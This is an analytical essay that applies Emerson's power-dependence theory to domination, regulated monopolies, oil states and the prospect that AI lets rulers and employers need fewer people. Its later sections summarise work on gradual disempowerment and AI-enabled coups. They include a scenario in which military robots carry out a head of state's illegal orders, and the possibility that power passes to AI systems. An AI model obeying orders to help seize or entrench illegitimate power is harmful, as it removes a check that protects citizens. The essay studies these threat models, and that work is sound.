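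Suppose leaving the college would cost the professor $10,000 a year. An unchecked dean could use this to get any service that the professor would mind less than losing that money. The actual dean can get the grades but can't get the car polished, although leaving would cost the professor the same $10,000 in both cases. We can fix the measure by calculating dependence separately for each demand. The dean can't stop the professor's salary for refusing to polish the car, so for that demand he has no more power than the lighthouse keeper has over a single captain. To learn this, we have to find out what the rules are and who would enforce them, since we can't learn it by counting the professor's other job offers.

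The coalition also settles less than it seems to. Imagine that the senior professors pass a rule that junior lecturers must polish the dean's car every Friday, and that everyone enforces it to the letter. Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, distinguish three views of arbitrariness, and these disagree about the lecturers:

- On Lovett's view, power is arbitrary if it is unconstrained. The rule constrains the dean, who cannot demand the polishing on a Tuesday, so to that extent his power is not arbitrary.
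- In Pettit's recent work, power is arbitrary if the people subject to it do not control it. The lecturers had no say, so the power over them is arbitrary.
- In Pettit's early work, which Arnold and Harris prefer, power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of those subject to it. The rule fails this test too.

In 2010, Lovett accepted the awkward implication of his view that even a system like apartheid might cease to be domination if it kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive. His reasoning has some force, because people who know exactly what their rulers may do to them have less to fear from a ruler's moods. But the rule about the car protects the lecturers only from the dean, and not from the senior professors, who could add the windows to the rule next week.

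Emerson's account doesn't resolve this dispute. He described an idealised group whose members all agree, and he regarded legitimation as mobilising collective support against those who challenge power. We can use his account to identify who has backing, but not to judge whether that backing is fair. Some philosophers even treat social backing as a sign of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Rafeeq Hasan's view that a mob boss who only makes threats does not dominate a shopkeeper, while a patriarch whose society expects his family to obey him does dominate them. Hasan thinks widespread acceptance of the patriarch's authority is part of what is wrong with it.

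### A village doctor and a water company

Vrousalis says in *Domination as Disempowering Power* that any acceptable theory of power must distinguish the power of doctors, teachers and parents from that of robbers, pimps and drug-pushers. Dependence alone cannot make this distinction. If a village has one doctor and the next is 60 miles away, her patients may need her more than addicts need any particular dealer, and she can easily do without any one of them.

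A village doctor's position is dominating if she can turn away anyone who annoys her. The villagers then have reason to laugh at her jokes and keep quiet about her unpaid bills, even if she has never refused anyone. If a medical board makes her treat everyone who comes, at a published fee, she has much less arbitrary power over them. But they still depend on her just as much, and the imbalance calculated from their alternatives is the same.

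But heavy dependence can make rules against abuse less effective. A patient may not report the village's only doctor because she could lose the doctor's goodwill, or the village could be left with no doctor at all if the board strikes the doctor off. A doctor in the next village would make complaining less risky, so better alternatives can help even where the rules already forbid abuse.

The choice of benchmark also matters for a regulated monopoly. Suppose a household's only alternative to piped water is delivery by lorry at $200 a month. An unregulated water company could charge almost $200, and the household would lose almost nothing by disconnecting. If a regulator caps the price at $50, disconnecting would cost the household $150. In a survey taken at current prices, customers would appear far more dependent under the cap, even though it stops the company from exploiting their need.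 If we use $50 as the benchmark instead, their dependence is $150 with or without the cap, so the score does not reflect the regulation at all.

The price cap may leave the company with other kinds of power over its customers. If it can choose which streets wait longest for repairs, it can still punish a customer who complains. Emerson doesn't confine power to one domain, which is useful here because we have to look beyond the price. And if the regulator can set any price it likes for any household, it dominates the customers in the company's place. Pettit sees the same difficulty in giving the state the job of preventing domination, since somebody then has to guard against the state.

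### Better products and bought-up rivals

Two firms can gain equal power over their customers in very different ways. Suppose firm A's payroll software gives a shop a net benefit of $60 a month after its price, and a rival's software would give the same. The shop does not depend on A. A could make the shop dependent by improving its software without raising the price, or by buying the rival and closing it.

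| Situation | Benefit from A | Benefit from the best alternative | Dependence on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| A improves its software | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| A buys the rival and closes it | $60 | $20 | $40 |

In both cases, A can now raise its price by almost $40 before the shop would do better to leave. The full increase would leave the shop with about $60 after the improvement, as much as it had to begin with, but about $20 after the purchase. The dependence score is a difference, so it doesn't show how badly off A could make its customers. Reporting the value of the best alternative alongside the score would reveal this.

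The two routes also differ in how they affect the shop's options. A added to them when it improved its software, but removed one when it closed the rival. Removing an option is the first form of interference on Pettit's list. The rival's owner agreed to the sale, but the rival's customers and potential customers did not. The shop therefore has a complaint against A that it would not have if A had only built better software.

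Even the full set of figures cannot show whether the shop has this complaint. If the rival's owner had retired and closed the business, the numbers would be the same as in the last row, although A would have done nothing to cause them. We need to know how A gained its power to judge whether it did so legitimately.

However, a power imbalance can count as domination even if it arose legitimately. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) argues that simply being able to pay people to do what you want gives you power over them, and that unequal power makes for unequal relationships. Pettit's test likewise concerns what A can do now. He adds that people may have a complaint about domination even when no one has done wrong, and can then address it to the state, which can put things right.

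For example, A's improved software might attract so many customers that the rival goes out of business. The shop would still get $100 from A, but its best alternative would fall to $20. Its dependence would then be $80, twice what it was after the purchase. A would have earned its position fairly, but its customers would need protection at least as much as if A had bought the rival.

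## What follows if AI lets rulers and owners need fewer people

The software firm still needs its customers' money, and the mill owner needs workers to run his mill, so customers and workers have some power in return. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that power to shrink. If machines could do the work of employees, soldiers and officials, the people who control governments, armed forces and large firms (*elites*, for short) would need others less.

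### The argument in steps

In Emerson's terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Elites restrain themselves partly because they need other people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI will become an alternative source of much of that work.
3. A party with a better alternative depends less on its partners.
4. So elites will depend less on other people, who will have less power over them.
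5. Other people's dependence on elites will not fall by as much.
6. So the power imbalance in favour of elites will grow.

Emerson himself linked better alternatives to lower dependence, and the bargaining experiments support the link. Suppose a workforce's dependence on its employer is 8 and the employer's dependence on the workforce is 6. The employer's advantage is the difference, 2. If AI reduces the employer's dependence to 2 and the workforce's to 7, the advantage grows to 5. If AI reduced both by 4, the advantage would stay at 2. So we need evidence that needing other people restrains elites, that AI can meet that need, and that other people will go on needing elites.

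Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people's wants partly because people steer them openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also rely on human work and thought, so they tend to do badly if they neglect people altogether. They expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence, even if nobody plans it, because firms and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to competitors that don't. Much of the lost power could pass to AI systems, they add, in which case elites would lose power too.

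Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the narrower danger that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company seizes control of a country. Even dictators now need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and a large workforce to keep the economy going. AI systems that obey one person could replace them all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about the supporters a dictator needs to run the state and prevent uprisings.

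According to the *Intelligence Curse* essays, states and firms look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. Silicon Valley firms, for example, have offered staff free meals and laundry to stop them leaving for competitors. The essays predict that firms and governments will stop investing in people once they can make more money from AI.

The arguments in all three works are much like Emerson's, but they start from other research. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Davidson and colleagues draw on the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on authoritarian rule, and the essays draw on the economics of countries rich in oil and minerals. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) cites Emerson's 1962 article, but it is about firms and their customers, not rulers.

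### A job worth 100 points

Suppose a job produces 100 points of value, and the worker could get 20 points elsewhere. An AI system could do the job at a cost of 80, so the employer's alternative is also worth 20. Under the equal-dependence split, each side gets its alternative plus half of the remaining 60 points, for a total of 50 each. The table shows how the split changes as the AI system gets cheaper.

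| Cost of the AI system | Employer's alternative | Employer's share | Worker's share | What each gains over its alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| 30 | 70 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

When the system costs 30, the worker gets half of what she used to, even though she is as good at the job as ever and her other options are the same. So far, this is what the argument predicts.

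When the system costs 20, the worker and the employer have nothing left to bargain over. She will not work for less than 20, and the employer can get the same work from the system at that price. Neither would lose anything if the other walked away, so neither has any power over the other. This conclusion doesn't depend on the equal-dependence split, which overstated inequality in many experiments, because any rule for dividing a gain requires a gain to divide.

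The gap between the two shares is a misleading measure of the employer's power over the worker here. It grows steadily from 0 to 60 and is widest in the last row, where she has left and he has no power over her, because he gets his 80 points from the machine. Even in the row above, only 5 of his 75 points come from dealing with her.

The worker's alternative may change too. Her 20 points might be the pay from another job that AI can also do. If that job disappears while the employer's alternative is worth 70, he gets 85 points and she gets 15. She now gains 15 points from working for him instead of 5, so she depends on him three times as much, even though he pays her less. He also gains more from employing her, because she will accept less. So if AI also removes a worker's other options, her relationship with her employer may last longer but on worse terms.

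### Dependence outside the job

After the worker leaves, the employer can no longer use her job to make her stay late or keep her opinions to herself. Without using force, he or anyone else can dominate her only if she depends on them in some other way.

Income support could give a government power over a citizen. Suppose a worker used to earn 50 points and pay 15 in tax, which left her with 35. Now she gets 20 untaxed points from elsewhere and another 20 from the government, so she is 5 points better off. But the government used to lose 15 points if she stopped working, and now she would lose 20 if it stopped paying her. Leaving aside votes and public services, she has gone from an advantage of 15 over the government to a disadvantage of 20. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such redistribution would give states economic leverage over their citizens and weaken the link between taxation and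 representation.

As with the village doctor, whether the government dominates her depends on the rules. If the law fixes the payment and the courts enforce it, officials have much less arbitrary power over her than if they can stop paying anyone who annoys them.

People may also come to depend on whoever controls their access to AI. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* uses Emerson's theory to describe firms whose AI systems keep long records of their dealings with customers. These records help a firm predict its customers' behavior, and customers can't easily get the equivalent elsewhere. Suppose a woman has used an AI assistant for ten years to manage her health and money. If she can't take its records with her, she would accept a much higher price before switching to a rival, while losing one customer would barely affect the firm.

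People can also suffer without anyone having power over them. Suppose an electricity company has one unit to sell. A household can pay up to 30 points for it, and a data centre would pay 50. The household goes without, though the data centre's owner needs nothing from the household and may not know it exists. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outcompete people in this way for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can't afford necessities.

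We can describe the household's problem as exclusion in an exchange network and predict it from the two bids. But comparing how much the household and the data centre depend on each other would not reveal it, because neither depends on the other. The *Intelligence Curse* essays likewise mainly predict neglect, with states no longer paying for schools and firms no longer hiring. A researcher who tracked only power imbalances might record an improvement as people stopped being needed.

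### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Workers get much of their power from being able to leave. Soldiers and officials can also stay and refuse a particular order, which Davidson and colleagues describe as a crucial check on power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy both refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him and lost their posts.

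Nixon then found a third official who carried out the order. Refusal protects people only if the ruler runs out of others who will obey, so here too the ruler's power depends on having alternatives. AI systems that followed any order would give a ruler an endless supply of alternatives.

A ruler's need for soldiers could also end abruptly. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided they could stop other forces from intervening. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers, and a plotter needs 10,000 to hold the capital. If all the soldiers are human, he has to win over thousands of them. If robots that obey him replace 10,000 of the soldiers, he doesn't have to win over anyone, even though nine-tenths of the army is still human. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to how much a ruler still needs people.

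AI may also increase the force that elites can use, through better surveillance and autonomous weapons. A dependence score does not measure this force, just as it does not measure a robber's power to snatch a purse. Greater force and lower dependence make each other more dangerous. A ruler who does not need his citizens' work loses less by attacking them, and if he does not need human soldiers either, he can attack them more easily.

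All this assumes that a few people stay in control of the AI. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong found this implausible. The reader argued that AI able to do every job could also do the work of companies capable of creating military, chemical or biological threats, and so expected a dynamic and dangerous race rather than a stable order run by a few people. If that is right, elites may need fewer people but still lack secure power over them.

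### States that live on oil

No state runs on AI yet, but some governments get most of their income from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they live on the rent from a resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. If rulers restrain themselves because they need taxpayers, these states should treat their citizens worse than other states do, or at least give them less say.

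The *Intelligence Curse* essays quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two resource-rich states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of just over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Oman among the resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures here.

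Neither ruler needed much tax from his people, so the need for taxes can't explain why their policies differed so much. Eibl and Hertog think that ruling elites in such states choose policies in response to the threats they see to their rule. If so, the people of Oman may have had some power over the sultan because they could threaten his rule, even though he did not need their money. But even with better hospitals, they could not vote him out, and like the mill owner's workers, they lived well only as long as he chose to treat them well.

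The evidence on whether oil wealth hinders democracy is mixed. Andersen and Ross report that many studies have found authoritarian countries with more oil wealth less likely to become democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged these findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) because earlier researchers had compared different countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, and any lasting difference between them could explain why only one is a democracy.

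Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by using data going back to 1800 to see whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. In an earlier draft (2008), they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy or less complete democratic transitions. Andersen and Ross describe the published finding in similar terms.

In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their peers, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* acknowledges a broad consensus that oil and minerals can harm politics, but describes much disagreement about the details, including what the harm is. Some researchers see strong evidence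 for the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

The effect of resource money may depend largely on a country's institutions before the money arrived. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The *Intelligence Curse* essays also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided this harm. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) offers a possible explanation, using a formal model in which leaders whose discretion is not limited before they come to rely on resource money have little incentive to create limits afterwards.

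The essays suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to the essays, the curse is taking hold when other countries' figures start to look like these. But Norway and Congo get similar shares from resources and have very different living conditions, so this sign could easily be a false alarm.

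AI could make matters worse than oil does, because it could replace the human soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs, and because it will not run out, as oil one day may. But the United States, which Davidson and colleagues place at the frontier of AI development, had elections and independent courts long before any windfall from AI. The evidence from oil is therefore more worrying for people who already live under unchecked rulers than for citizens of established democracies.

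### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have also needed their people as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that wanted a motivated army of ordinary citizens had a reason to give them political rights. In Emerson's terms, the state's dependence on its citizens gave them power over it, and they used that power to get the vote.

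Some cases fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men who were too young to vote. Other cases fit it poorly. New Zealand let women vote in 1893, though it did not need them as soldiers. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history during the Second World War but held no free elections.

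The Soviet government desperately needed its soldiers as a group, but it could punish or replace any soldier who refused to fight, and it made organised refusal almost impossible. Soldiers, like strikers, gain power from being needed only if enough of them can refuse together.

To judge what AI might do, we also need to know whether people lose their rights when the state stops needing them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States stopped in 1973. Neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. This suggests that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. But both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so these cases don't show what would happen if a government didn't need its citizens at all.

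### How far AI has replaced people

Davidson and colleagues say that the coups they describe would require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. It would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly exist within five or ten years.

Broad economic figures at that time gave little sign that machines were taking over human work as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at around 60 per cent and say it had stayed remarkably stable for over a century. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world spends about half its GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, on human labour. Employers still depended heavily on people, but they also stood to save a great deal by replacing them.

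Employment figures may be an even weaker measure of dependence. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which the size of the workforce is fixed and wages adjust until everybody has a job, so automation moves tasks from people to machines without changing the number of people in work. In such an economy, employers could come to need each worker much less while unemployment stayed at zero.

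To find out whether AI makes employers depend less on their workers, we could ask employers how much they would lose if a particular team left, and how much of that loss AI could make up. We would learn more this way than by counting the firms that use AI or tracking hiring. The count would include both a law firm that gives its lawyers an AI assistant and one that has replaced half its lawyers with AI, though the first may need its lawyers more than before. A fall in hiring for jobs that AI can do would be better evidence than the count, as long as we could rule out other causes such as high interest rates. But if the fall affected mainly beginners, it would concern people whom employers could already replace fairly easily.

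### Work that becomes more valuable

AI could also make some workers harder to do without. Suppose the worker in the job worth 100 points can now produce 200 with AI, while AI alone would give her employer 70. After subtracting his alternative of 70 and hers of 20, they have 110 left to share. They split this equally, so he gets 125 in total and she gets 75.

Her share of the total has fallen from a half to three-eighths, but her pay has risen by 50%. She also has more power over the employer, who would now lose 55 points without her. He would have lost 30 when she worked without AI and could be replaced by a system costing 80. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds something similar in a model of a competitive economy, where policies or technologies that raise labour's share of income can lower wages, and those that reduce it can raise them. A falling labour share is therefore poor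 evidence that workers are losing power.

The worker in this example keeps her gains only while AI alone can do much less than she and AI can do together. If the employer's alternative rises to 120, she is back to 50 points. If it rises to 180, she and the employer have nothing left to bargain over. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path of this kind for the whole economy, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If they are right, we could infer little about what comes later from rising wages in the early years.

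Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, claims to derive the collapse from a standard production model. His simplest version treats AI as a form of capital. With L for human labour, K for ordinary capital, M for AI capital and A for overall productivity, output is:

Y = A(K + M)^α L^β

The wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output:

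w = βA(K + M)^α L^(β − 1)

In the second equation, the wage rises as firms use less labour, because β is less than 1 and the power of L is therefore negative. If β is 0.6 and firms cut their use of labour by nine-tenths, the wage rises to about 2.5 times its earlier level. More AI capital raises it further. This version of the model therefore supports the idea that the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and contradicts Stiefenhofer's conclusion that the wage falls to zero as firms use less and less labour.

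Later in the paper, Stiefenhofer measures human economic power by the share of firms' spending on labour, including AI labour, that goes to people. He assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so his index can't show that they will. The index can also move in the wrong direction. If people and AI each do half the work at $30 an hour, it is 0.5. If the price of AI then falls to $3 and human pay stays the same, the index rises to about 0.91, even though employers now have a much better alternative to people.

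Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. The *Intelligence Curse* essays give the example of teachers. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but this helps teachers only if somebody pays for schools. A government that expects no future taxes from the pupils has less reason to fund them, and parents who have lost their jobs can't afford to. People's wish for human company or care therefore gives workers power over elites only if elites share that wish or depend on the people who have it.

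### Votes, law and norms

Elites have reasons for restraint besides needing people's work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners show how much these powers can matter. Most do little paid work and none serve in armies, but many democracies pay them pensions, and politicians are often afraid to make cuts. This counts against the view that governments care only for people whose work they need.

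Power-dependence theory can accommodate this, because elected politicians need votes and AI can't cast them. But AI could make votes cheaper to win. Suppose a politician could win a town's support either by building a clinic or by running a persuasion campaign that costs $2 million. The voters could hold out for a clinic that costs almost $2 million. If AI cuts the cost of the campaign to $200,000, she still needs their votes just as much, but she can get them by offering far less.

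*Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who must win majority approval in uncertain conditions. These elites have an incentive to divide the public, and they can do so faster when persuasion is easier. When two elites compete, either can also gain by making opinion more cohesive to shut out the other, so the overall effect on polarisation is less certain.

People can give work to AI without giving up control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation would lead to disempowerment only if these safeguards also failed. In Emerson's terms, people who can replace a system have an alternative to it, and so depend on it less.

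Laws restrain elites partly through people whom elites need. In Emerson's example, the faculty limits what a dean can demand. Judges, officials and soldiers similarly limit a president by refusing to help him break the constitution. If AI systems that obeyed only the president replaced these people, the constitution could restrain him much less without any change to its text.

Norms might still restrain a ruler who needs fewer people, as concern for fairness restrained the stronger bargainers in Cook and Emerson's experiment. But Molm's participants used coercion more when their victims couldn't retaliate, so some of what looks like decency may be fear of retaliation. If a ruler had nothing to fear from his people, only decency would restrain him, and republican theorists would say that he dominated them even if he always treated them decently.

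AI systems could also refuse to break the law. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI follow laws and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to buy military robots, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots carry out his illegal orders. If the developers had put the law first and the training had worked, the robots would have refused those orders, even after he had dismissed all his soldiers. He would then depend on whoever could change the robots' training instead of on soldiers.

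## Which ways of restoring balance would remain

An employer who replaces his staff with AI has to worry about whoever supplies it, like the ruler with robot soldiers. By Emerson's reasoning, AI therefore reduces how much the employer depends on others, but also moves some of that dependence from his staff to the supplier.

Suppose a firm pays 1,000 clerks a total of $60 million a year for work worth $100 million to it. Any one clerk can leave without doing much harm, and a strike is hard to organise. The firm then dismisses them all and buys the same work from an AI developer for $20 million. The developer can stop the work with a single decision, so it has the leverage the clerks would have had only if they had formed a perfectly united union.

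How much the developer could charge depends on the firm's best alternative. If a rival would do the work for $25 million and switching would cost $5 million, the firm will pay up to $30 million in the first year. Without a rival, it will pay up to $60 million, because above that it would do better to rehire the clerks. Once the clerks have moved away or forgotten the job, the firm loses that option and the limit rises to $100 million.

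### The suppliers' own suppliers

AI developers depend on other companies in turn. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to list its risks. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, these include its reliance on chips made in Taiwan, chiefly by TSMC, and on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing. Some of these companies sell competing models and could favour their own products. Anthropic also warned that it might lose access to electricity or water, so power companies and local authorities have some leverage too.

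Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. But SpaceX would also struggle to replace a customer that pays it $37 billion a year, so the contract suggests mutual dependence more than an advantage for either side.

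Most people who control these suppliers are elites themselves. Their power may restrain a particular ruler or owner, but it helps other people only when a supplier happens to object to the same things those people do.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program in which software developers write code with the help of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, one of the most valuable companies in the world, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI explained that companies owned by Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken its terms before. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands.

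SpaceX had other options. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was already training a model jointly with Cursor. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Its models will stay in the program, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses them.

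We can't tell from this who had the power advantage. OpenAI won promises about use but withdrew its threat, and neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports some guesses, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power. If those guesses are right, each company needed the other, which would explain why the cutoff never happened. The developers who used Cursor had no part in the talks, but they could protect themselves by switching to another model or program.

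### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can depend on a model developer in the same way. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), he wrote that American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

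Hegseth was complaining about dependence, and he could escape it by switching suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes, but moving the work took much longer. MeriTalk reports that in June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the transition was about two-thirds complete. Anthropic's leverage therefore lasted for months but shrank with each system the Pentagon moved.

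Besides ending the Pentagon's own business with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered its contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. In a March ruling quoted by Fortune (2026), the federal judge Rita Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company. The measures resemble blacklisting a union organiser more than simply dismissing one.

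Lin ruled against the government again in August, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion under a different law. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while Lin's order still blocks the broader designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

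### Doing without

Ordinary people have less to withhold than Anthropic does. They can still try Emerson's four balancing operations. But some proposals of this kind change how much one side needs the other, while others only make people better off without strengthening their position.

People can withdraw, or want less, without anyone else's permission. In 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to an offline life to their constitution. A person who can file a tax return on paper depends less on whoever runs the online system. But this works only if the tax office keeps accepting paper, so in practice the right preserves an alternative rather than reducing what people want.

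People could probably learn to do without an AI companion, but not without an income. If they stopped hoping for good schools, a government that doesn't need their work would lose nothing. Giving up that hope would reduce the measured imbalance without improving their lives, as it did for the tenant farmer who gave up on owning land.

### Models that no one can take back

People can also look for other sources of what AI companies provide, such as *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't take it back in a dispute over terms.

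The protection this gives depends on the gap between open models and the best closed ones, and on what users do with them. If a closed model would save an accounting firm $50,000 a year and an open one $42,000, the firm will pay at most $8,000 for the closed one. But if competitors use the closed model to undercut the firm and take its clients, the open model may be worth only $10,000 to it. The firm would then pay up to $40,000 for the closed one, even though the technical gap is the same.

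In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models will be enough. The best closed models may keep or widen their lead, and people may need capital to profit from open ones. A company with 10,000 chips can do far more with a free model than a household with a laptop.

Free models also create a problem for people who work for a living. A clerk who can run a model at home depends less on AI developers, but her employer can run it too. In the earlier example of a job worth 100 points, if a free model lowered the cost of AI from 30 to 20, neither of them would depend on the AI developer, but the clerk would lose her job.

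Public computing would help people who have a use for a model but no machines to run it on. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Its users would depend less on the large cloud companies and more on the state, so it matters whether officials could cut off a researcher who criticised them.

Shared ownership could replace part of a lost wage. A company normally has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so it can't single out one shareholder and stop their income, as it could with a worker's pay. But shares don't always bring control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares could get richer without gaining the power to change what the company does.

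### Cash payments

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year, could earn $20,000 from odd jobs instead, and starts to receive $15,000 a year from the government whether she works or not. She would have $65,000 with the job and $35,000 without it. Losing the job would still cost her $30,000, so measured by subtraction, she depends on her employer as much as before.

That calculation leaves out how much she values the extra $30,000 she gets from the job. If her rent and food cost $30,000, she could not have managed without the job before, and now she can. Her alternatives have improved no more than her position in the job has, but she values the extra money less, so her employer has less power over her. A benefit paid only to people without a regular job would narrow the gap between her income with and without the job to $15,000.

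The employer and the government need her no more than before, and she now also depends on whoever controls the payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it. The next year, the state's supreme court held that the payment depended on politicians' annual decisions.

Cash can therefore reduce a worker's dependence on her boss while she is employed. Once AI has replaced her, cash still makes her less poor, which is a good reason to pay her. But she still has nothing that elites need, so the fact that the payments help her is little reason to expect them to continue.

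### Admiration and consent

Elites may still want things machines can't supply, such as other people's respect. Status-giving works by making the stronger party care about that respect. The Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010, invites billionaires to promise publicly to give away most of their wealth. Donors gain some admiration by signing and would presumably lose some if they broke the promise.

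The pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force, and the donor still chooses where the money goes. Admirers also have to be able to withhold their admiration together. If half the public despises an owner, he can live among the half that adores him. He may also care only about what other billionaires think.

Rulers want consent partly because people who accept a government obey it with less policing, which saves the government money. AI that made surveillance and policing cheap would reduce that saving. Some rulers might still value consent for its own sake, which would give people some power over them, but people would have no way to instil that value in other rulers.

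### Bargaining over data

In the remaining operation, the weaker side unites to limit the stronger side's alternatives. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to do this with the information that AI developers train on.

Vincent and colleagues start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Publishers and inventors have survived through copyright, patents, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting what is useful from a mass of text. Because AI makes extraction easy, they expect the gains to go to whoever can gather and process the most information, and producers to lose their incentive to make more.

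Under their proposal, trusted organisations would negotiate on behalf of large groups. They could ask for payment, for reports on how developers use the data, or for limits on what the resulting systems may do. The limits are the most interesting for Emerson's theory, because people could use a developer's need for data to restrain the developer in other ways.

Suppose five newspapers cover a region and a developer would pay up to $10 million for current news from any one of them. If they compete, the price falls close to zero. If they unite and split the gain equally with the developer, they get $5 million, or $1 million each. If one paper stays out, the developer can buy from it cheaply, and the price the other four can get falls close to zero again.

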